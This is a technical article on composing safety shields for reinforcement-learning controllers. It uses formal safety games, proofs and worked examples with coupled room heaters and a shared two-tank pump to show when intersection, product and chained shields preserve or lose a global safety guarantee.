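# When composing component shields preserves a global safety guarantee

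## What a shield guarantees and what composition must keep

A shield is a filter between a controller and the system it steers. At every step, it lets through only actions after which the controller can still avoid an accident forever. The controller is often trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, and this training does not rule out a disastrous choice in a rare situation. Engineers therefore compute the shield separately, from a model of the system and a statement of what must never happen, so its guarantee holds however well or badly the controller learned. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields to guard hardware designs too complex to verify, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to learning agents.

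Computing one shield for a large system is often infeasible because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to compute one for a line of three cars and stopped after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the computation done. When they cut the largest allowed gap between cars from 200 to 50, the single shield took 78 minutes to compute, while separate shields for the individual cars took 3 seconds in total. Savings of this size are the reason for using component shields, each of which covers one agent, one specification or one region. A designer needs to know when component shields together give the same guarantee as a single shield.

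### The safety game

The model behind a shield is a game with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a table T that lists, for each state s and action a, the set T(s, a) of possible next states. The controller picks an action, and then the environment, meaning everything outside the controller's command, picks any state in T(s, a). The game does not use probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues turn a probabilistic model into such a table by counting every transition with a probability above zero as possible, so the resulting guarantee is absolute. In other versions, including the one in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), the environment moves first and the controller replies, but the ideas are the same.

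A safety specification is a set φ of safe states that the system must never leave. The controller wins a play if every state in it belongs to φ. The state must therefore contain whatever the specification refers to. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but unsafe at high speed, so position alone cannot determine whether the car is safe. The paper proves that a shield for a limit on the k-th derivative of position (speed is the first, acceleration the second) can work from the last k positions, and that for every k ≥ 2 some games require at least that much memory.

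A state can be safe now and already lost. The winning region W is the set of states from which the controller can stay in φ forever whatever the environment does, and repeated deletion finds it. Start with W₀ = φ. In each round, delete every state that has no safe action left, meaning no action whose possible successors all lie in the current set:

W₍ₖ₊₁₎ = { s in Wₖ : some action a has T(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ }

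The sets only shrink and there are finitely many states, so the process stops, and the final set is W. W is called a greatest fixed point because another round leaves it unchanged and it contains every other subset of φ in which each state has an action guaranteed to keep the system inside the subset. The controller can stay in W by always taking such an action. If a state was removed in round k, the environment can force an accident from it within k steps.

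A hot water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues illustrates the deletion. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The level is counted in whole litres, so levels 1 to 99 are safe. The state records the level, the valve setting and how many more seconds the setting is locked. The first round deletes the states with an open, locked valve and a level of 98 or 99, because the valve must stay open and two more litres may bring the level to 100. The second round deletes the states at level 96 or 97 with the valve open and locked for two more seconds, because the next second may lead to a state deleted in the first round. No other states near the top of the tank are deleted. A closed valve at level 94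 is still a winning state, since the controller can leave it closed, but opening it there may lead to level 96 with the valve locked for two more seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above level 93, which is the figure Alshiekh and colleagues report. The same calculation at the bottom of the tank forbids closing it below level 4.

A winning shield offers at least one action in every state of W and never permits an action that might leave W. The most permissive shield, written σ*, permits every action that keeps the play in W:

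σ*(s) = { a : T(s, a) ⊆ W }

Brorholt and colleagues recall that the most permissive shield is unique and equals the union of all winning shields. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) also notes that every safety game the controller can win has one. The union works because the controller can stay safe from any state in W, regardless of how the play arrived there, so an agent may switch between safe strategies at any time. Such switching can fail when the agent must reach a goal. In *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives*, Avni, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) describe a coffee robot with one policy that heads left to a first destination and another that heads right to a second. Each policy succeeds alone, but a robot that alternates between them moves back and forth between two middle positions and never reaches either destination.

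### Masks and corrections

Alshiekh and colleagues attach a shield in one of two places. A masking shield ("preemptive" in their terms) gives the agent the list σ*(s) before the agent chooses. A correcting shield ("post-posed") passes on the agent's proposed action if it belongs to σ*(s) and otherwise substitutes a fixed member of σ*(s). This kind suits a finished program that cannot accept a list. It must also stay in place after training, because an agent trained with it may keep proposing unsafe actions.

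Masking and correcting shields both come from the same winning strategy, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) shows that a correcting shield interferes as little as possible when that strategy is the most permissive one. For a single shield, the choice is mostly practical. The choice matters more with several shields, because a mask passes on a set of actions that another mask can narrow further, while a correction passes on only one action.

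### Three ways to compose

When several shields filter the same action, the natural composition is intersection: an action is permitted only if every shield permits it. Brorholt and colleagues define this composition only for shields that share at least one permitted action in every state. This condition need only hold in states that the composed system can reach, and shields that meet it are compatible. Avni and colleagues use intersection at runtime, with agents that take turns steering a single path through a graph and are each responsible for one objective. They prove that the agents cannot in general guarantee safety without sharing their sets of safe actions. In their method, every agent announces its set, and the agent whose turn it is picks from the intersection.

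When agents have separate controls, their masks combine as a product. A joint action consists of one action from each agent, taken at the same step. Each agent receives its own mask, and the system permits every combination of actions the masks allow. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) call such a set of joint actions an action rectangle in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. For example, if two agents can each stay or go and their masks allow both actions, the rectangle contains four joint actions. The product can also be written as an intersection. Brorholt and colleagues extend each agent's mask to joint actions by leaving the other agents' actions unrestricted, and then intersect the extended masks.

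Correcting shields compose in a chain. The agent's proposal goes into the first shield, each shield's output goes into the next, and the system executes the last shield's output. Bloem and colleagues define serial composition for a design and its shield, and a chain repeats this operation for each additional shield.

### Two demands

Whatever the operator, the composition must not permit any run that contains an unsafe state, and it must permit some action in every state that a permitted run can reach. Both requirements are part of Alshiekh and colleagues' definition of a correct shield and Cano and colleagues' definition of a winning strategy.

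A shield must leave at least one action available. Without this requirement, a shield that forbids everything would count as perfect, because it permits no runs and therefore no unsafe ones. Physical systems keep changing even when no action is permitted, as when a car keeps rolling or a tank keeps draining. Bloem and colleagues make the same point about circuits: their shield has to respond within the current time step and cannot halt the design. A state in which the composed shield permits no action is a blocking state, where the shield no longer protects the system.

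### Intersection fails only by blocking

For intersection, one of the two demands comes free.

*Lemma.* Suppose shields σ₁, …, σₙ filter the same action in the same game, and each takes the full state as input. Suppose also that each σᵢ keeps its own winning region Wᵢ closed, meaning that if s is in Wᵢ and a is in σᵢ(s), then T(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ. Then from any state in W₁ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ, every action that all the shields permit leads only to states in that intersection.

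*Proof.* Take a state s in all the winning regions and an action a in all the permitted sets. For each i, closure gives T(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ. So T(s, a) lies in every Wᵢ at once, which is the claim. ∎

Repeating this argument at each step shows that a run that starts in the common region never leaves it. Each Wᵢ lies inside its own safe set φᵢ, so the run satisfies every specification. The proof does not show that the shields have any actions in common, and they may have none. Suppose that in some state the controller can only turn left or right, a left turn leads to a state one specification forbids, and a right turn leads to a state the other forbids. Each shield alone allows an action, but no action is allowed by both.

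If all the shields are most permissive and their permitted actions have an empty intersection at some state, no controller can satisfy all the specifications from that state. A controller that could would need an action that keeps every specification winnable, and every most permissive shield would permit that action. Stricter shields may block even when such an action exists. For example, two shields that each permit only one of the same two harmless actions block whenever they choose differently. In either case, fixing the problem starts with finding the blocking states and the states that lead to them.

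Control theorists encountered this asymmetry long before shields existed. *Modular supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham and Ramadge, 1988) gives conditions for controlling a plant in modules when the legal behaviour is an intersection of component restrictions. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) combines supervisors, which enable and disable events in a plant, by allowing only the events that every supervisor enables. In its example of a factory with three machines and a buffer, a single supervisor for all the rules has 96 states and 302 transitions, and a handful of small supervisors in conjunction have exactly the same effect.

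They also found that supervisors that never block on their own can block when combined. In their theory, blocking means that the plant can no longer complete a task. This conflict does not arise for pure safety rules, because a supervisor can disable every event under its control and let the plant wait. An agent that has to act at every step cannot wait, so its shields must be compatible.

### Where real compositions leave the lemma

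The lemma requires one game, the full state, the same action, and regions that stay closed. Component shields save computing time largely by dropping some of these requirements.

Many component shields observe only part of the system's state. In a small example from Brorholt and colleagues, two agents each control one bit, both bits start at 0, and only the state (1,1) is unsafe. A shield that reads one bit and accepts any value that occurs in some safe state will accept both 0 and 1. If both agents have such a shield, they can reach (1,1) in one step. Brorholt and colleagues therefore accept a local value only if it is safe with every possible value of the variables the agent cannot observe. A shield can also have a wrong model of the rest of the system. Alshiekh and colleagues count any play that departs from the model as won by the controller, so the shield guarantees nothing after the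 departure. This is reasonable for a model of the weather but riskier for a model of another agent that is still learning, since a shield built on the assumption that a neighbour stays put loses its guarantee when the neighbour moves.

Separate masks can be a problem even when every agent observes everything. An agent's mask constrains only its own entry of the joint action, but whether the next state stays in that agent's winning region may depend on the other entries. When it does, closure fails, and the rectangle can contain an unchecked combination. Closure is restored if each component is a robust local shield, meaning one that is winning whatever the other components do. The lemma then applies to the extended masks, and blocking is impossible because a product of non-empty lists is never empty.

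The lemma's guarantee can fail when shields run in a chain, because a later shield can overwrite an action that an earlier one approved. Bloem and colleagues use the example of a crossing between a highway and a farm road, where the two lights must never both be green, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. Suppose the highway has green and the controller proposes green for both roads. A shield that enforces only the changeover rule lets this through, since green has not yet passed from one road to the other. The next shield, which forbids green on both roads, must then replace the proposal. If its fixed replacement is red for the highway and green for the farm road, the output breaks the changeover rule that the first shield enforces. Red for both roads would have satisfied both rules, and intersecting the two permitted sets would have kept that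 option available. Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues (2022) study enforcement monitors, a broader class of correcting filters, and prove that chaining them is sound for certain subclasses of regular properties (those that a finite automaton can recognise) but not for all regular properties, while one of their parallel schemes works for all of them.

The last gap is in the specifications, and no composition operator can close it. Composed shields enforce the conjunction of the local specifications, which may not imply the global one. For example, if two machines share a fuse that blows at 15 amperes and each shield keeps its own machine's current below 10, the fuse can blow even though both shields work correctly. Adalat and colleagues therefore require that the local obligations together imply the global specification, and Brorholt and colleagues require that the intersection of the local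 safe sets lie inside the global one. Brorholt and colleagues call it "an art" to choose local properties that meet this condition and that the components can still enforce.

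## Two rooms with separate heaters: when independence is enough

Two neighbouring rooms each have a unit that can cool, idle or heat. Room 1 has temperature T1 and control u1, and room 2 has T2 and u2. Each control takes the value −1, 0 or 1, and both temperatures, counted in whole degrees, must stay between 0 and 4. From one step to the next they change as follows:

T1' = T1 + u1 + k·u2

T2' = T2 + u2 + k·u1

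The prime marks the next value, and k measures how much of one unit's effect reaches the other room. There are 25 safe joint states with nine joint actions in each, so a shield must allow or block each of 225 state-action pairs. For any k, a single shield for both rooms can maintain safety from all 25 states, because leaving both units idle keeps the state unchanged. The value of k matters only when each room has its own shield.

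### Rooms that do not affect each other

With k = 0, each room's temperature depends only on its own unit. Room 1's most permissive shield allows settings 0 and 1 when T1 = 0, −1 and 0 when T1 = 4, and all three in between, for a total of 13 permitted choices over the five temperatures. Room 2's shield is the same. The product of the two masks allows 13 × 13 = 169 of the 225 combinations of temperatures and settings. Each of the other 56 would take a room out of range on the next step, so a single shield for both rooms forbids the same 56.

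This holds well beyond the example. Consider n components, where the state s has parts s₁, …, sₙ and a joint action a has entries a₁, …, aₙ. Suppose that three conditions hold:

- Separate controls: each component sets its own entry of the joint action, and every combination of entries is possible.
- Independent specifications: the global specification φ holds exactly when each part sᵢ lies in its own safe set φᵢ.
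- Non-interfering dynamics: the possible next values of sᵢ depend only on sᵢ and aᵢ. Write Tᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) for the set of these values.

*Product theorem.* Under these conditions, the global winning region W is the product W₁ × … × Wₙ of the local winning regions. In every state of W, the most permissive global shield permits a joint action exactly when each component's most permissive local shield permits that component's entry.

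*Proof.* Run the deletion procedure on the whole system and on each component side by side. At the start, the global set is φ, which is the product of the φᵢ. Suppose that after some round the global set X is still the product of the local sets Xᵢ. A state s survives the next round if some joint action a has T(s, a) ⊆ X. Because X is a product, this inclusion holds exactly when Tᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) ⊆ Xᵢ for every i. Entries combine freely, so a suitable joint action exists exactly when every component has a suitable entry of its own, and that is the condition for each sᵢ to survive its local round. The global set is therefore a product after every round, including the last. The same equivalence applied to W shows that a joint action is permitted globally exactly when each of its entries is permitted locally. ∎

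The components may still share an environment. If a cold spell can lower both rooms by a degree at the same moment, the two disturbances are correlated, but each local shield already allows for that drop in its own room. The proof uses only the range of possible next values for each component, not how the components vary together.

Adding a rule that the rooms must never both be at 4 degrees is enough to break the condition on specifications. At T1 = T2 = 3, heating both rooms is the only unsafe action among the nine joint actions. No pair of separate masks allows exactly eight of the nine, so the masks must either allow the unsafe action or also forbid some safe ones.

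Where the theorem applies, it saves a lot of work. Ten such rooms have almost ten million joint states, but ten separate shields only have to cover five temperatures each, or 50 in all.

### Shields that ignore the coupling

With k = 1, each unit affects both rooms equally. Suppose the designer keeps the masks computed for k = 0. Room 1 is at 4 degrees and its mask permits u1 = 0. Room 2 is at 2 degrees and its mask permits u2 = 1. The next temperature in room 1 is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. Each shield worked correctly on its own model, but neither model included heat passing between the rooms.

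These masks allow 169 combinations, 30 of which take at least one room out of range. They also forbid 18 harmless combinations, such as heating room 1 while cooling room 2 when T1 = 4, where the two effects cancel.

A robust local shield for room 1 treats every value of u2 as possible. The next temperature may then be T1 + u1 − 1, T1 + u1 or T1 + u1 + 1, and all three are safe exactly when T1 + u1 is 1, 2 or 3. This gives a tighter mask:

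| T1 | Mask computed for k = 0 | Robust mask for k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 3 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0 |
| 4 | −1, 0 | −1 |

Every temperature keeps at least one setting, so the deletion procedure removes nothing and room 1 can stay in range from any starting temperature. By symmetry, so can room 2.

*Robust-shield theorem.* Suppose that each of n agents sets its own entry of the joint action and that every combination of entries is possible. Suppose also that each agent i has a shield σᵢ and a region Rᵢ ⊆ φᵢ such that, in every state s of Rᵢ, σᵢ(s) is non-empty and T(s, a) ⊆ Rᵢ for every joint action a whose i-th entry is in σᵢ(s). Then, from any state in all the regions, the combined masks never block, and every run they permit satisfies all the specifications φᵢ.

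*Proof.* The second property says that each mask, extended to joint actions, keeps its region Rᵢ closed. By the lemma on intersection, permitted runs therefore never leave the common region, which lies inside every φᵢ. In each state there, every agent has a permitted entry and any selection of entries is a possible joint action, so the masks do not block. ∎

Unlike the product theorem, this theorem places no condition on the dynamics and allows the specifications to concern the same variables. It requires a starting state that lies in every region, but such a state may not exist when the specifications overlap.

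It also needs every combination of actions to be possible. At T1 = T2 = 0, the robust masks for k = 1 permit only heating in both rooms. If the building's power supply cannot run both units on heat at once, the only permitted joint action is unavailable and the composition blocks. Brorholt and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for agents that each observe only some of the variables. They model an agent's action as possibly leading to any outcome that some hidden state and some action by the other agents could produce. Their setting allows joint actions to be unavailable in some states, so their theorem applies only when the combined shield exists.

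### The price of robustness

The robust masks for k = 1 are safe, but they forbid almost half of what a single shield would allow. When both rooms are at 4 degrees, the robust masks permit only full cooling in both, which takes both rooms to 2. A single shield would permit six of the nine joint actions there, including leaving both units idle. When room 1 is at 4 and room 2 is at 0, the robust masks make room 1 cool while room 2 heats. The effects cancel, so both units run at full power forever to hold temperatures that would also stay the same if both units were idle.

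The table counts the combinations of state and joint action, out of 225, that each arrangement permits.

| k | Masks computed for k = 0 | Unsafe among these | Robust masks | One shield for both rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 169 | 0 | 169 | 169 |
| 1 | 169 | 30 | 81 | 157 |
| 2 | 169 | 70 | none exist | 113 |

With k = 2, the neighbour's unit changes room 1's temperature by two degrees, and room 1's own unit changes it by only one. Suppose a robust shield for room 1 had a non-empty region, and let b be the highest value of T1 in it. At b, room 1's best action is to cool. If room 2 heats at the same moment, the next temperature is b − 1 + 2 = b + 1, which is outside the region. So no robust local shield exists. The deletion procedure gives the same answer in two rounds, removing temperatures 0 and 4 first and then 1, 2 and 3.

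A wider safe range would not help, because the argument works for any highest temperature b. A thermometer in the other room would not help either, because the equation for T1 contains u2 but not T2, and room 1 has to choose before u2 is known. In this example, robust shields exist only for k up to 1, where the neighbour's effect is no stronger than the room's own.

Yet leaving both units idle keeps all 25 joint states safe when k = 2. The absence of robust shields therefore shows only that neither room can guarantee its own safety alone. Brorholt and colleagues say their theorem is often of little practical use for this reason. Local shields may not exist, because an agent that reasons only from its own view cannot count on any agreement about who does what. Promises between agents can supply that agreement.

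This loss is well known in control engineering. *Distributed MPC* (2016), on predictive control of connected subsystems, calls treating the interaction between subsystems as a disturbance "sensible, yet conservative". It also gives a case in which one subsystem loses its guarantee because the disturbances are larger than it was designed for. Room 1 would lose its guarantee in the same way at k = 1 if someone doubled the power of room 2's unit, even though nothing in room 1 had changed.

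*Computing control invariant sets of nonlinear systems* (2022) compares this approach with a more optimistic one, which treats the neighbour's influence as an extra input that the subsystem can set. The optimistic approach gives a region that is too large. With k = 2, it would let room 1 heat at 4 degrees because full cooling in room 2 would bring the result down to 3. Treating the influence as uncertain avoids this error, but it takes more computation, and the resulting region is often small and sometimes empty.

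### When measuring the neighbour helps

In real buildings, the heat a room gains from its neighbour depends mostly on the neighbour's temperature. A controller can measure that temperature before it acts, which makes local shields easier to find.

Nilsson and Ozay (2015), in *Synthesis of separable controlled invariant sets for modular local control design*, study linear subsystems that are coupled in this way. Each subsystem i has a state xᵢ and an input uᵢ that affects only its own state. They look for sets Xᵢ that meet the following condition:

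for every xᵢ in Xᵢ there is an input uᵢ such that, for all neighbouring states xⱼ in Xⱼ and all disturbances, the next xᵢ is again in Xᵢ.

As written, the condition requires a single input that works for every state the neighbours might be in. If the controller can measure xⱼ, "for all xⱼ" moves in front of "there is an input", and the controller can choose a different input for each neighbouring state. In both versions the neighbours range only over their own sets Xⱼ, so each subsystem's guarantee holds only while the others stay in theirs. Because the sets depend on one another, the usual iterative methods are hard to apply, so Nilsson and Ozay search for all the sets at once by convex optimisation.

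They use the sets to compute, for each state, all the inputs that keep the subsystem inside its set, which amounts to a mask. They show that local controllers can pursue their own tasks within these masks, and that if each controller achieves its task, the combined system achieves all of them.

Meyer, Girard and Witrant (2017), in *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models*, measured how much a room's controller gains from taking account of the neighbouring rooms' temperatures. They modelled four heated rooms in a ring, divided each room's permitted temperature range into equal intervals and computed controllers in three ways. The first design used a central controller based on the full model. The second gave each room a controller that also took account of the temperatures in the two adjacent rooms. The third gave each room a controller that used only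 that room's temperature and allowed for any safe temperatures in the adjacent rooms.

With 20 intervals per room, there were 160,000 joint cells. The central controller could keep the building safe starting from 145,180 of them, the neighbour-aware controllers from 143,480, and the own-room controllers from none. With the finest heater settings tested, the central computation took more than five hours and the neighbour-aware one less than four seconds. With only five intervals per room, however, the neighbour-aware controllers also covered no cells, while the central one covered 525 of 625. In a ring of 20 rooms, which the central method could not handle, the neighbour-aware controllers covered the whole safe set after about three seconds of computation.

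The own-room design failed in the four-room test because no heater setting could keep room 2 between 19 and 22 degrees for every possible combination of its neighbours' temperatures. One neighbour could be anywhere from 17 to 22 degrees and the other from 20 to 23, so the sum of their temperatures could vary by 8 degrees. In the model, room 2's next temperature includes 0.45 of that sum at each step, so it could vary by 3.6 degrees for the same heater setting, which is more than the 3-degree width of its permitted range.

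Meyer and colleagues also prove that when the local models share no state variables, the product of the most permissive local controllers is the most permissive controller for the composed model. This is compatible with the empty result because the composed model already includes the worst the neighbours could do. The loss occurs when the engineer builds the local models, before any controller exists. When the models do share variables, the composed controller is still safe, but it need not be the most permissive. It can even be empty when none of the local controllers are, because the local regions may disagree on the shared variables.

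*Compositional Synthesis of Decentralized Robust Set-Invariance Controllers for Large-scale Linear Systems* (2019) allows a subsystem's dynamics to depend on both a neighbour's state and control input, and seeks a set of states and a set of permitted inputs for each subsystem. The two rooms are a small case in which only the neighbour's input affects each room's dynamics.

### Independence in a specification

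The product theorem assumes that the designer has already divided the system into components. But often the designer has a single list of requirements and wants to know whether it can be divided. The same question arises in reactive synthesis, which derives a program automatically from its specification.

*Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Geier and Passing, 2021) gives a precise criterion. It divides the variables into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the program sets. A specification's language is the set of infinite sequences of variable values that satisfy it. The specification is realizable if some program produces only sequences in that language, whatever inputs arrive.

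The composition L₁ ∥ L₂ of two languages contains every sequence formed by merging a sequence from L₁ with a sequence from L₂ when the two agree on their shared variables. L₁ and L₂ are independent sublanguages of L if L₁ ∥ L₂ = L.

For example, suppose output o₁ must come on at some point and output o₂ must eventually answer every request i. This specification splits into one part for each output. If "and" becomes "or", it no longer splits. Any behaviour of o₁ is then acceptable as long as o₂ answers every request, and any behaviour of o₂ is acceptable as long as o₁ comes on at some point. The specification therefore restricts neither output on its own, so merging the two parts allows every sequence, including those in which o₁ never comes on and o₂ leaves a request unanswered.

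Their Theorem 3.1 concerns two subspecifications that together cover all the variables and share only inputs. If the languages of the subspecifications are independent sublanguages of the original specification's language, then the original specification is realizable exactly when both subspecifications are.

The proof has two directions. If both parts are realizable, their two programs can run side by side without contradicting each other, because they set different outputs. The sequence they produce merges a sequence from L₁ with one from L₂, so it belongs to L. If one part is unrealizable, the environment has a counterstrategy, a way of choosing inputs that makes every program violate that part. The environment can use the same counterstrategy against the full specification by ignoring the other part's outputs and setting the remaining inputs arbitrarily. The resulting sequence violates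 one part, so it is not in L₁ ∥ L₂, which is L.

The two conditions correspond to separate controls and independent specifications in the product theorem. Theorem 3.1 covers safety requirements and also requirements that something must eventually happen. But it guarantees only that suitable programs exist, and does not produce a most permissive shield.

Checking a finished program is easier to divide into parts. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) checks a program against m guarantees by checking each one separately. The guarantees may share outputs, because the program has already fixed every output and no later choice can bring the guarantees into conflict.

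### The output dependency graph

Comparing languages directly takes a lot of computation, so Finkbeiner and colleagues also give a quick test that uses only the text of the specification. It first rewrites the specification as a conjunction of as many separate requirements as possible. It then draws a graph with one node for each output and an edge between any two outputs that occur in the same requirement. Each group of outputs connected by a chain of edges becomes its own synthesis problem. If one requirement contains u1 and u2, and another contains u2 and u3, all three outputs belong together even if no requirement contains both u1 and u3.

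The test never splits outputs that must stay together, but it can miss a valid split, because two outputs may appear in the same requirement without constraining each other. Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore also describe an exact method that works on automata. It tries different divisions of the outputs and checks whether the merged parts allow any sequence that the original forbids.

They tried both methods on 346 benchmarks from SYNTCOMP, the competition for synthesis tools. Only 207 of these have more than one output and so could be split. The graph method split 39 and took less than 26 milliseconds on every benchmark. The exact method split 43 and proved that 90 of the 207 cannot be split, but it timed out after an hour on 79 others.

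With the 39 split specifications, the synthesis tool BoSy solved nine more benchmarks than before, and another tool, Strix, solved five more. The largest gains came on large problems. BoSy took 1,526 seconds to solve a cockpit display specification as a whole, but about 2 seconds to solve its eight parts. It also solved a split specification for a buffer with three receivers in under 28 seconds, although neither tool could solve the undivided version within an hour. Splitting made some small problems slower to solve. For example, BoSy's time on an eight-part shift benchmark rose from 0.4 seconds to 2.2.

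Tool builders adopted the method quickly. *Improvements to ltlsynt* (2022) describes how the synthesis tool ltlsynt solves requirements with disjoint outputs separately, and *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2022) lists the decomposition among the changes in ltlsynt's 2021 entry. Decomposition can also allow a faster method to be used on part of a specification. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) has such a method for one class of specifications, and it lists twelve benchmarks that are not in that class as a whole but split into parts, at least one of which is.

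### The plant must be part of the specification

Theorem 3.1 has no condition about dynamics because it has no separate model of the plant, the physical system under control. The specification must therefore describe how the outputs affect the world. If it doesn't, the test can wrongly classify two parts as independent.

Suppose a designer turns the masks for k = 0 into requirements: when T1 = 4, u1 must not be 1; when T1 = 0, u1 must not be −1; and likewise for room 2. No requirement involves both u1 and u2, so the dependency graph has no edge. Both parts are realizable, and the programs for the two parts together satisfy every requirement on the list. In a building with k = 1, however, they can choose u1 = 0 and u2 = 1 at T1 = 4, which heats room 1 to 5 degrees. This does not contradict the theorem, because the list does not include the requirement that T1 stay in range.

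No program can satisfy the requirement "T1 and T2 always stay between 0 and 4" on its own either, because the temperatures are inputs, which the environment may set to anything in the formal problem. The designer has to add the physics as an assumption, so the requirement becomes "if both temperatures start in range and always follow the two equations, then both stay in range." For any k other than 0, the equation for T1 contains both u1 and u2, so the graph joins the two outputs and the rooms become a single problem.

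With k = 0, each equation contains only one output, but the simple graph still joins the two outputs. When the test rewrites the specification as separate requirements, each guarantee keeps all the assumptions, so both equations appear in both requirements. A second theorem by Finkbeiner and colleagues lets the designer drop an assumption if it shares no variables with the guarantee or the other assumptions, and if the program cannot make it false. Room 1's guarantee then keeps only room 1's equation and room 2's keeps only room 2's, so the specification splits.

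The last condition matters because an "if … then" requirement also counts as satisfied when its "if" part is false. Suppose the model's temperature scale ends at 7 and a program keeps heating. The equation will eventually give a temperature of 8, which the model cannot represent. The assumption is then false, so the program satisfies the formula by overheating the room. The designer can prevent this by making the modelled temperature stop at the ends of its scale.

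Even when the specification is written correctly, the graph shows only whether the rooms are coupled, not how strongly. Because u2 appears in the equation for T1, a coupling of 0.01 produces the same edge as a coupling of 2. With k = 1, the graph links the two rooms, although their robust shields compose safely. Independence is therefore sufficient for safe composition but not necessary. If the graph links two rooms, the designer can still look for robust shields.

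Another option is to compose the models and keep a single shield. Kim and Arcak (2018), in *Abstractions for Symbolic Controller Synthesis are Composable*, note that many methods for separate controllers require a certificate that no controller's actions interfere with another's specification, and that finding a suitable way to divide the system often takes case-specific work. They instead build small models of a plant's parts and join them into one model that preserves the coupling between them.

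For six systems that influence one another through their average state, building the model in parts and joining them took about six minutes, while building it in one piece had not finished after eight hours. The joined model has 8.8 × 10¹⁴ transitions, and building a shield for it still requires solving the safety game on the joint state space.

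## One pump and two tanks: shields that share a control

The two rooms each had a control of their own. In a plant with two tanks and one pump, two safety rules depend on the same control. Tank X has no outlet and must not overflow. Tank Y loses one unit to its users at every step and must not fall below a minimum level. At every step, the controller turns the pump off (a = 0) or on (a = 1), and a running pump adds one unit to each tank. Let x be the level of tank X, and let y be the number of units in tank Y above its minimum:

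x' = x + a, where x must stay at most 3

y' = y + a − 1, where y must stay at least 0

The plant starts at (x, y) = (0, 2). Because x never falls and y never rises, only twelve safe states can occur, with x from 0 to 3 and y from 0 to 2.

For tank X alone, the deletion procedure starts with levels 0 to 3. Turning the pump off leaves x unchanged, so every level has a safe action and the procedure deletes nothing. The most permissive shield allows both pump settings at levels 0, 1 and 2, but only off at level 3. For tank Y alone, turning the pump on leaves y unchanged, so the procedure again deletes nothing. The most permissive shield allows both settings when y is 1 or 2, but only on when y is 0.

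Each shield therefore keeps its own tank safe forever, whatever action the controller selects. From the starting state, the X shield lets the pump run for three steps in total, and the Y shield lets it be off for two.

### A dead end after five steps

Now let both shields mask the same pump, so that the controller may choose only settings that both permit. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

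y' − x' = (y + a − 1) − (x + a) = y − x − 1.

The difference y − x starts at 2 and falls by one at every step, whatever the pump setting, so it is −3 after five steps. While both tanks are safe, x is at most 3 and y is at least 0, so the difference can be −3 only at (3, 0). Every permitted run is therefore at (3, 0) after five steps. No run gets stuck earlier, because the X shield requires 0 only when x = 3 and the Y shield requires 1 only when y = 0, so they conflict only at (3, 0). There are ten of these five-step runs, one for each ordering of three steps with the pump on and two with it off.

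At (3, 0), the X shield permits only 0 and the Y shield permits only 1. The intersection is empty and the composition blocks.

A blocking state is not always a disaster, since a more careful controller might avoid it. Here none can. Running the deletion procedure on both rules together removes all twelve states in six rounds:

| Round | States deleted |
|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 0), (3, 1) |
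| 3 | (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) |
| 4 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) |
| 5 | (0, 1), (1, 2) |
| 6 | (0, 2) |

Each local shield can keep its own tank safe from every level, but the joint winning region is empty. The plant violates only one condition of the product theorem, which is that the tanks must have separate controls. The specifications are independent, and neither tank's level affects the other's. Together, the two masks permit 17 of the 24 combinations of state and pump setting, but none of the 17 belongs to a run that stays safe forever.

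Larger tanks only postpone the problem. If tank X could hold 300 units and tank Y started 200 units above its minimum, the shields would block after exactly 500 steps. An engineer running 400-step tests would find nothing wrong, no matter how many tests they ran or which controller they used.

### The same shields as correctors

Suppose the engineer installs the two shields as correctors in a chain. Up to the fifth step, the chain behaves well in either order, because at most one of the shields has anything to correct. At (3, 0), the outcome depends on the order:

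| Order of shields | Proposal | After the first shield | After the second shield | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | (4, 0) |
| X, then Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | (4, 0) |
| Y, then X | 0 | 1 | 0 | (3, −1) |
| Y, then X | 1 | 1 | 0 | (3, −1) |

The controller's proposal does not affect the outcome in either shield order. With the Y shield last, tank X overflows on the sixth step and continues to overflow because the Y shield keeps the pump on. With the X shield last, the pump stays off and tank Y falls below its minimum.

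In the earlier traffic-light example, a better replacement (red for both roads) would have satisfied both rules. At (3, 0), no setting satisfies both, so better replacements cannot help.

Chaining the shields makes the composition unsafe instead of blocked, and makes the conflict harder to notice. When two masks conflict, a program that intersects them gets an empty list, which it can report as an error. A chain always produces a setting, and each shield does what its designer intended. To detect the conflict, the engineer would have to compare the chain's final output with every shield's permitted set.

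### Default actions and priorities

A common remedy is to define a default action for states where the masks share no action. With a default of 0, the pump stays off at (3, 0), which keeps tank X safe forever but lets tank Y become unsafe. A default of 1 does the reverse. The composition no longer blocks, but it permits runs that contain unsafe states.

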